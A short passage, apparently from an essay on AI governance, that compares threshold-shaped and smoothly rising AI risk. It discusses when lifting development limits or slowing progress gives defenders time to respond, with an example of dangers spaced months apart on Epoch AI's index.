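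If risk jumps at a threshold, successive limits offer more protection when developers lift them because oversight has improved, as Pachocki proposes, than when they lift them because earlier models seemed safe. Every model below the threshold seems safe. A better monitor could still help with the first model above it, provided that the monitor works on models more capable than those it was tested on.

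If risk rises smoothly, exactly where each limit is set matters much less, and the main difficulty is agreeing on how much risk to accept. With a cap on research compute, people would not have to choose a final level of risk, but they would still have to agree on how much progress to give up each year.

Slower progress is most useful when there are several cliffs and people can respond to each one. At half the recent pace of progress, two dangers ten points apart on Epoch AI's index would arrive about 17 months apart instead of nine, giving defenders eight more months to learn from the first. If there is only one cliff, defenders have no earlier danger to learn from, and a year's delay reduces the risk only if people use the year to prepare.
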